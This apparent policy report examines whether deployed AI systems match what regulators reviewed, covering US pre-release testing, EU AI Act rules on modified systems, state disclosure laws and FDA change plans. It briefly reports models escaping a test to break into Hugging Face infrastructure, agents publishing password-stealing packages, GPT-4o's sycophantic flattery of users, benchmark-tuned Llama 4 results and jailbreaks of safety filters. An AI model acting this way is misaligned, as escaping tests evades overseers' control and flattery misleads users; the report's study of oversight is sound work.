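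Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had been told to stop publishing, so the public has only the company's summary of their assessment. Still, this is a documented case of a government testing a changed filter before users got it, which an ordinary pre-release review doesn't guarantee.

Anthropic handled blocked requests differently in its apps and its API. In the apps, the request passed automatically to Opus 4.8, and the user got a notice. The API refused by default and gave a reason, but developers could opt to have another model answer. A reviewer who tested only the API with its default settings would have seen a refusal where an app user got a full answer from an older model.

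When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to models and safeguards. It also promised to share new safeguards built in response to significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, so that officials could test them independently. That promise doesn't clearly cover a filter loosened because it blocks too much, though regulators have at least as much reason to review a loosened filter as a tightened one. The new biology classifier of August 7, which sent far fewer requests to the older model, was a change of this kind.

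### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced the same pressure before it launched GPT-5.6, which it had planned to open to everyone on June 26, two weeks after the Fable 5 order. It showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web put the number at roughly 20. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to reach wider access.

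On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes that report, OpenAI's announcement, and a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called the limited launch "bad news".

The reported restriction limited who could use GPT-5.6, not how it behaved. A staged release can still help with the submission gap. The first partners use the real product for their own work, so they may find problems that a laboratory test would miss, and the developer can fix them before millions of people have access. But those fixes may make the public version different from the one officials examined, so officials would need to examine the final version to know what they had approved.

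### Who tests first?

In September 2026 the American government also tried to control when Britain could test American models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had done so. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access before the launch.

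Three weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official explained to Politico that "they're American companies and this has been our policy with every new frontier model", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the request had been made.

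The policy can't have kept every model from Britain before release. AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, and it also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Perhaps the Americans only wanted to review models first, or they applied the policy unevenly.

The dispute eased in October. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), The Telegraph then reported that Washington had reversed its request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Narayan conceded that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence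 of any outcome".

The order of testing matters because the time before a launch is short. AISI found its first Fable 5 jailbreak within hours and was still improving it on launch day. If American testers use most of the time before a launch, British testers may start too late for the developer to act on what they find. Testing after launch lets AISI examine the deployed system itself, but by then it can no longer prevent a flaw from reaching the public.

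### Is the voluntary scheme a licence in practice?

The order says explicitly that it does not create a licence. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without new or existing legislation to authorise it, and that the courts would quickly have stopped an attempt. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's reading, calls the order voluntary in form but notes how much it sets up, including the classified tests and a review window that the government manages.

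The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the scheme "voluntary" in name only. It notes that two weeks after the government took Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI agreed to limit a launch it had wanted to open to everyone, then waited for a go-ahead. The think tank sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. An anonymous AI executive reached a similar conclusion, telling Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime".

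The order can't compel a developer to submit a model, but the government has other powers that can hurt a company that refuses. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that developers probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. There is less evidence of a standing review system, largely one suspension and one delayed launch. Both happened before the framework was finished, and the suspension followed a specific security report rather than a refusal to take part in testing.

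In the summer of 2026, the American scheme worked much like a licence for the largest American developers, because they had reason to think they needed the government's consent. But a licensed company normally knows the standard it has to meet, how long a decision can take and how to appeal. A licence can also specify the approved product, so that an inspector can later check whether the company has changed it. The government's informal go-ahead has no such terms, or at least none that the public can see. The government can therefore delay a launch, but no clear rule requires the launched system to be the same as the reviewed one.

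### The accord on auditors

A separate voluntary accord provides for checks on companies' own controls. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks whether the controls work, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

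At a White House meeting on December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines of December 31, 2026, for forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, and January 31, 2027, for having minimum standards for internal controls. They will also aim to have the board committee meet by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

The accord could address the submission gap better than a single test before launch, because its controls apply during deployment as well as training. An auditor who returned regularly could ask what had changed since the last visit and who had approved it. But the accord creates no legal duty, and the companies hire the auditors who judge them. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", as KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)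 reports. The accord's text leaves open the possibility of making its steps law later. The companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

### Making review mandatory

Anthropic, whose product was unavailable for 19 days, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that sets out a transparent process based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. It cites two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. According to De Mooy, another bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems.

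That bill uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier systems. A developer can calculate this number before training starts, but it can't predict the result of the NSA's classified tests. De Mooy points out, however, that a small amount of further training can change a model's abilities without pushing it over the threshold. The same problem would arise after approval if computation alone determined whether a changed model needed a new review.

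Other proposals would keep the classified tests but divide up the work. Under the June order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access, notes that there are no published rules for choosing them, and thinks this will shut out smaller firms and researchers.

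A mandatory scheme would need a rule for what happens when testers run out of time. The June order sets a maximum of 30 days but doesn't specify when that period begins or what happens if the work is unfinished. De Mooy proposes that the developer could then release the model unless the government names a legal power to block it and gives its reasons in writing. Officials could also choose something between approval and refusal, such as a limited release or a short delay to gather specific evidence.

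Release by default would stop officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. It would also let a model through if a centre with a $10 million budget had too few people to test it. Blocking by default would avoid that, but a slow or hostile administration could then hold up a company indefinitely without finding anything wrong.

The 30-day review period also creates a problem when a developer improves a filter during the review. Suppose testers find a jailbreak on day 20 and the developer replaces the filter on day 25. If the change restarts the 30 days, the developer has a reason to delay fixing smaller flaws until the review ends. If it doesn't, the testers have only five days to examine the filter that the public will get.

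## When must an approved AI system be reviewed again?

An approval covers a system as it was when assessed, so a law that requires approval also needs a rule for which changes require a new review. If every change does, companies have a reason to delay fixes. For example, they would have a reason to put off adding a filter if adding one restarted America's 30-day review. But a rule that exempts almost all changes soon leaves people using a system that differs from the one assessed.

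### Who assesses a high-risk system in Europe

The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Some are safety components of products that other laws regulate, such as medical devices. The rest serve purposes listed in an annex, including recruitment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. A general chatbot usually falls outside both groups.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms, attach the CE mark and register it in an EU database, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a law-firm blog post. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the provider assesses its own system, without an outside body, for every purpose in the annex except biometrics. A provider of biometric systems,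 such as face recognition, may assess itself only if it has fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to do these assessments. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure.

Most of the official standards were still in preparation in May 2026. If they aren't ready in time, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, all biometric providers will need a notified body.

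The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because of these delays. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the rules for systems with a listed purpose apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Providers therefore don't have to carry out these assessments yet, and nobody knows how strictly authorities will interpret the rules on changes.

The amendment also clarified that systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Selling a single unit before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could stay outside the high-risk rules for years if its design stayed the same. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Companies thus have a reason to launch early and then change as little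 as possible. Software that needs frequent updates may not keep the exemption for long.

### When a changed system counts as new

An AI system that has passed its assessment must be assessed again after a substantial modification, because it is then legally a new system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

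It is unclear how much a change must affect compliance to require a new review. Recital 128, part of the Act's preamble, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Read literally, that would cover a great many updates. But the Act borrows the idea from EU product law, where a software update can count as maintenance if it doesn't affect compliance. When a new assessment is needed, official guidance on product law lets a company reuse tests of anything the modification didn't change.

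CERRE works through the case of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department starts using it to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, because both the purpose and the risks have changed. Other changes are harder to classify:

- The retailer retrains the system on the past year's applications, and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
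- The retailer lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor supplied. The code and weights stay the same, but different people get interviews.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which makes the rankings noticeably more or less accurate.

The think tank suggests that official guidance should cover changes to filters, safety thresholds and system prompts as well as fine-tuning. The Act's definition allows this because it covers the whole system, not just the weights. In June 2026 the Commission was still writing its guidance. The paper appeared in a series that members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or gave input to, though its author takes sole responsibility for the paper.

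A system can also become less safe when nobody has modified it. In another of the think tank's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second to raise the alarm if they deteriorate afterwards. The second system uses the first one's score to set its alarm threshold. The first vendor then recalibrates its scores to make them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores unlike those it was tested on, and may miss patients it would have caught before. Each vendor can truthfully report that it made no substantial modification.

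Developers often run live experiments, sending a random share of users to a new version to compare it with the current one. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It provides a regulated route for such tests of high-risk systems but appears to provide none for general-purpose models, so it is uncertain whether a new version of a general-purpose model has legally been released when some users already receive it.

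### Changes planned in advance

A provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in the first one. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after sale if the provider set them out in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation. The definition of a substantial modification goes further by excluding any change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment. A scheduled retraining by the company's engineers could therefore be exempt too.

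The provider can choose how much to put in the plan. A narrow plan is easy to test but soon stops covering new updates. A broad one could last for years, though the provider would have to show that the system stays safe across the whole range. Changes that go beyond the limits in the original risk assessment still require a new review. For most listed purposes, however, the company that writes the plan also approves it, and an official may see it only if something goes wrong.

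### Monitoring after sale

Providers must also monitor how their high-risk systems perform in use, following a plan included in the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply.

A company can monitor an update by running the old and new versions on the same cases. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds on the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on cases where they give different answers. If they disagree on 0.4% of cases, the new version's error rate can't be more than 0.4 percentage points higher, whichever version is right. The company can measure disagreement without paying anyone to work out the correct answers. If the versions disagree too often, people check a sample of the disputed cases.

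In replayed tests on 785 pairs of model versions, 56% of the harmless updates needed no human checking. When people did have to check, the method needed a median of 327 labelled cases, compared with 2,906 for random checking. The method could suit a system that sorts applications or flags X-rays, but its guarantees don't cover judgments of open-ended text, such as a chatbot's conversations. A difference that is small overall can still be large for a small group, so a company would need to check important groups separately, which the method allows.

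### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A different part of the Act covers models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers don't need approval before release. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them.

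The main test for a "new" model depends on who changes it. Under European Commission (2025) guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. This threshold has the same weakness as the one in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, because a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

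The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that anything the developer does after the main training run, including fine-tuning, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer's duties still apply for as long as the model is on the market.

The voluntary Code of Practice gives those duties more detail, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. Examples include further training that changes the model's capabilities, access to new tools, a major change in how people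 use the model, and evidence that a safeguard works less well than the developer thought. If the developer causes the change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before making the change available.

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is about to replace it. A model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed faces lighter requirements. For example, its developer need not publish a summary of the report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

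Of these rules, this one comes closest to covering a loosened chatbot filter, because under the Code, filtering questions and answers is one of the safeguards that can justify a release. But the developer decides whether the new filter has "materially" weakened the case for release. The AI Office receives the report, but its approval isn't required.

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts. Under Article 93 it can require safeguards, restrict the model or have it withdrawn. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It could use them to test the deployed system months after launch, but a new version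 doesn't automatically trigger an evaluation.

Incident reports are one way for the Commission to learn that a model needs another review. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with packages, some of which tried to steal passwords. The Act's definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems with a specific purpose, so it is unclear which incidents involving general-purpose models developers must report.

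### Why disclosure is not approval

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

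SB 53 leaves the meaning of "substantially modified" largely to these large developers. Each must publish a safety framework that covers how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Two developers could make the same change and lawfully reach different answers. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that ignores its own framework.

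New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. Both laws require developers to publish a report for new and substantially modified models. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days.

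Under either law, a developer can publish its report and release the model on the same day. No official has to read the report first, test the model or agree that the risks are acceptable. The state also doesn't learn much more if something goes wrong later. LawAI points out that a developer reporting an incident in California only has to give its date, describe it briefly, explain why it had to be reported and state whether the company was using the model internally. Under SB 53, the state's emergency office can't demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the law.

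A dated public statement about a model's safeguards can still help researchers detect a submission gap, because they can compare it with the model's later behaviour. But if a developer decides that a change isn't substantial, the old report stays up and the public may not learn about the change.

### Approval by similarity: American medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical devices containing AI since the 1990s and has authorised more than 1,000 of them. Most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the difference raises no new kinds of safety questions and the new device is at least as safe and effective.

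Clearance is quicker than proving from scratch that a device works, and it often doesn't require a clinical trial. A cleared device can then serve as the predicate for the next one. After several clearances, a device may differ considerably from the first, even though each differed little from the one before. Some AI devices can be traced back to predicates that contained no AI.

A manufacturer needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software, the questions are whether the change creates or alters a risk of serious harm, changes a measure that controls such a risk, or could significantly affect clinical performance. The manufacturer usually makes this judgement itself and keeps a record for inspectors. It must compare the changed device with the version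 the FDA last cleared, so it can't split a large change into small ones and assess each separately.

Under this system, a manufacturer that retrained its AI model every few months might need a new clearance each time. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. According to the FDA's guidance, a plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and the results a new version must achieve before release. The third covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will control the risks.

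If an update follows the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails a test or goes beyond the listed changes, the plan doesn't cover it. A manufacturer also can't use a version updated under a plan as the predicate for another device, and must use the version the FDA reviewed instead. This stops unreviewed changes from accumulating from one device to the next.

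The European exemption for planned changes is similar, but the FDA examines the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas a recruitment company in Europe can write and accept its own plan. The American approach is harder to apply to a general chatbot. A manufacturer can specify that a new version must detect at least 95% of collapsed lungs on a fixed set of X-rays, but it is much harder to specify acceptable performance for every conversation a chatbot might have.

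### What happened to cleared devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, about 6%, were linked to 182 recalls. Around 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation.

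The early recalls suggest that review missed problems which ordinary use soon revealed. They don't show how often updates caused the faults, because the totals combine faults present at clearance with faults introduced later. A recall may also be only a software correction, and it may involve a part of the device unrelated to AI. Devices authorised in 2024 had little time to be recalled, so the share eventually recalled will probably be higher than 6%.

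There is less evidence on accuracy after clearance. Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, studied 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only on previously collected data. To see why that matters, they trained their own models to detect collapsed lungs using X-rays from one hospital, and the models did markedly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Because these were research models, the experiment shows that performance can drop between hospitals but not how often this happens with cleared products.

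In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's adverse event reports on roughly 950 AI devices and concluded that the reports were insufficient for judging safety and effectiveness. The FDA's database depends on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. Doctors will probably report a broken scanner, but they may never notice that their software misses slightly more tumours than it did last year.

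### One filter and one round of fine-tuning

Suppose a company uses its own frontier model in three products: a chatbot, a recruitment tool sold in Europe, and an FDA-cleared program that flags urgent X-rays in American hospitals. In March the company replaces the filter in all three with one that blocks fewer answers. In May it fine-tunes the model's weights. Assume that Europe's high-risk rules already apply and that the company has signed the Code of Practice.

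| Product and rule | New filter in March | Fine-tuning in May | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, EU Code of Practice | Updated report first, if the filter materially weakens the safety case | Updated report first, if new capabilities materially weaken the safety case | How much weakening is "material" |
| Chatbot, SB 53 | Probably no new report | New report if the model is "substantially modified" | The developer sets the criteria |
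| Recruitment tool, EU AI Act | New assessment if compliance is affected and the change was unplanned | Same test, and more likely to be met | How large the effect must be |
| X-ray program, FDA | New clearance if safety or effectiveness could change significantly, unless a plan covers it | Same test | Borderline effects, which the manufacturer judges first |

The filter matters least under SB 53, because that law refers to a modified model. A filter is normally separate software, so replacing it probably doesn't modify the model, even if the chatbot now answers dangerous questions it used to refuse. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company's published report still described the old filter as a main safeguard, the state might argue that the report had become misleading, but it isn't clear that leaving it online would break that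 rule.

For the recruitment tool, the effect of replacing the filter depends on what the old one blocked. If it only removed swear words from summaries of applications, replacing it would hardly affect compliance. If it stopped the model from mentioning applicants' health or ethnicity, a looser version could lead to discrimination, and the company would have a much weaker case for calling the change routine. In the X-ray program, a filter that holds back uncertain findings reduces false alarms but may also hide real findings, so the FDA would probably regard it as part of the device's clinical performance.

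Fine-tuning is easier to recognise as a change than the filter is, but it doesn't automatically trigger a review either. The company could have included it in its European plan or its FDA plan. Under the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the fine-tuned model would still be the same model, however much computation the company used. In China, the company would have to repeat its own safety assessment if the update counted as "important".

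The two changes may also matter more together than separately. In March the company might reasonably decide that the looser filter is safe because the model itself refuses most dangerous requests. In May it might decide that the fine-tuning is safe, even though it makes the model slightly more willing to answer, because there is a filter. To catch the combined effect, the company would have to compare May's product with the version it originally assessed, including the old filter. The FDA's guidance calls for that kind of comparison, and the EU's definition suggests it by referring to the initial assessment. SB 53 has no equivalent, so a developer could compare each version only with the one before and never find a change large enough to report.

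## How often does the deployed system differ from the one tested?

Most rules on repeat reviews let the developer judge whether a change matters. Outsiders can check that judgement only if they can see the change, and they usually can't. The public evidence therefore consists of a few well-documented incidents, some tests that researchers repeated months later, and a survey of what companies disclose.

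### A different version on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Maverick, one of its new Llama 4 models, on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. It came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public, and users soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the answers on the leaderboard. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

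Meta had partly disclosed the difference. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) reports that Meta had labelled the entry "experimental" and described it as optimised for conversation, and that LMArena's rules didn't expressly forbid customised models. LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned the model to please human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightened its policies. By September 2025, it allowed only generally available models on the leaderboard (LMArena, 2025).

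Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

The drop from second place to 32nd probably exaggerates the difference, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score. The votes also measured which answers people liked, not which model was safer. But LMArena could put both versions through the same test and publish the results, unlike a government that keeps its tests secret.

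### Changes behind an unchanged name

In the best-known early study of drift in language models, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and again in June. They found large differences in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code (recounted in Facchini, 2026, *Auditing a Moving Target*). OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models.

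Many people took the results as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had mistaken a change of format for a loss of ability. By June, GPT-4 had started putting formatting marks around its code. The test ran each answer exactly as written, so these answers failed even when the code inside the marks was correct. The objection weakens the claim about ability, but GPT-4's behaviour had still changed, and a customer whose software ran its answers directly would have had to fix that software.

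OpenAI later began attaching a code called a system fingerprint to some API responses, to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of these fingerprints for six OpenAI model names over two months. None of the names, including those of dated snapshots, referred to a configuration stable enough for an outsider to rely on. A new fingerprint may only mean that OpenAI changed its servers, with little or no effect on the answers, so the result is better evidence of how often configurations change than of how often behaviour does.

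### How long does an audit stay true?

Facchini's study, published in November 2026, measured changes in behaviour by having language models act as a venture capital fund. Each model read a start-up's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. In the main comparison, Facchini kept the pitch the same and varied only the founder's name, pronouns and university, to see how the model treated founders of different gender, origin and education. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 requests in total.

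Of the four models in the first round, Facchini could re-test only one under the same name a year later. Developers had retired two, and a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. The fourth was a dated snapshot of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which in principle should not have changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders, and in 2026 €12,966 more. An advantage for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The penalties for attending a Chinese or British university instead of an American one had shrunk by 60% and 79% respectively.

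Some of this could be chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. But the results changed much less when Facchini repeated the test after five weeks. For elite education and French names, the change over the year was at least four times as large. A joint test of all nine effects in the audit also found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). After a correction for testing nine effects, however, no single effect had changed significantly at the level of the founders' names. The evidence that the overall pattern changed is therefore stronger than the evidence about which biases changed. Facchini also couldn't determine whether OpenAI had replaced the model or only changed how it ran the model, and hadn't recorded in 2025 which model actually answered.

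Facchini then compared the four original models with their successors. Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but each successor had a different overall pattern of bias from its predecessor. In the clearest example, DeepSeek's older model funded elite-university founders about 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor about 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in the amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by more than two-thirds. DeepSeek's two models were tested a year apart, as were Google's and Mistral's, so the passage of time may explain part of the difference.

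Facchini infers that language models in general have this bias, because they learn from similar data, and that it therefore survives a change of model. But an audit result describes one model on one date and no longer applies once the provider changes that model. New York City requires bias audits of AI hiring tools and accepts a result for up to a year. The providers Facchini examined promise between zero and six months' notice before retiring a generally available model. In both cases where Facchini could compare promised with actual notice, the provider gave three months instead of six, although OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons.

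Facchini recommends that regulators audit whole families of models, require every response to identify the version that produced it, and repeat an audit when the provider changes the model. Auditing a family makes sense for a bias its members share, but it would reveal much less about a separate safety filter, such as the one Anthropic replaced when it brought back Fable 5.

Some models also gave different results when nobody had announced a change. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders by 0.71 standard deviations in September and 0.88 in October. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference changed about as much between the first and second halves of a single run as it did over five weeks. Facchini repeated each of these runs only once, which isn't enough to measure normal variation. A regulator that gets a different result on a second test would therefore need several more tests before concluding that the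 company had changed anything.

### An update that passed its tests

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had tested the version it released. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes automated tests, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a live trial with a small share of users. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some of the experts thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive reactions.

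Users' reactions also contributed to the problem, because the update had made their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a training signal, and people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery.

OpenAI expected its update to GPT-4o to be subtle and didn't announce it proactively, but ChatGPT's users noticed the difference within days. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI agreed that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old model, the updated model, and the updated model with new instructions. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out, researchers who had evaluated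 GPT-4o a few days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied.

Government testers would probably have missed the problem before the launch too, unless they had looked for flattery. Reviewers who concentrate on weapons and hacking have little reason to do so. OpenAI later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch and to announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's account also gives one of the few published figures on how often a chatbot changes. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year in ChatGPT, or about one every ten weeks. A review of the May 2024 version would have been several major updates out of date by the following spring, not counting changes to filters and system prompts.

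### The Grok images

xAI's chatbot Grok is available on the social network X, on its own website and in an app. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that after Grok gained an "edit image" button on X in late December 2025, there were complaints that people were using it to undress women and children in photographs.

It isn't publicly known what tests the button went through before launch. X's published risk assessments described generative AI as a significant source of risk but didn't mention Grok by name, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European research group AI Forensics. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an investigation on January 26 into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's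 features. One question was whether X had sent the Commission a risk assessment before deploying them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*. If X hadn't, the Commission had no earlier assessment of these features to compare with what users got.

The evidence of what users got is much better. AI Forensics collected 20,000 images that Grok posted on X between December 25 and January 1, without selecting for any kind of content. In 53% of them, people wore very little. About 2% showed people who appeared to be under 18, though not all of those were scantily dressed. Users could get such pictures with simple requests, without a jailbreak. Researchers could measure the problem so quickly because Grok posted its images publicly. The same failure in a private chatbot would have been much harder to measure.

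On January 9, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still let people make pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Grok's website also produced far more explicit pictures than Grok did on X, so an inspector who tested only the version on X would have missed the most explicit ones. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) attributes such differences to the fact that one model can have several interfaces.

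By January 13 and 14, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people wearing very little had dropped below 10%. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added safeguards, which X announced on January 15. But the new paywall had also changed who could make requests, and the publicity may have changed what people asked for, so better filters may not explain the whole drop.

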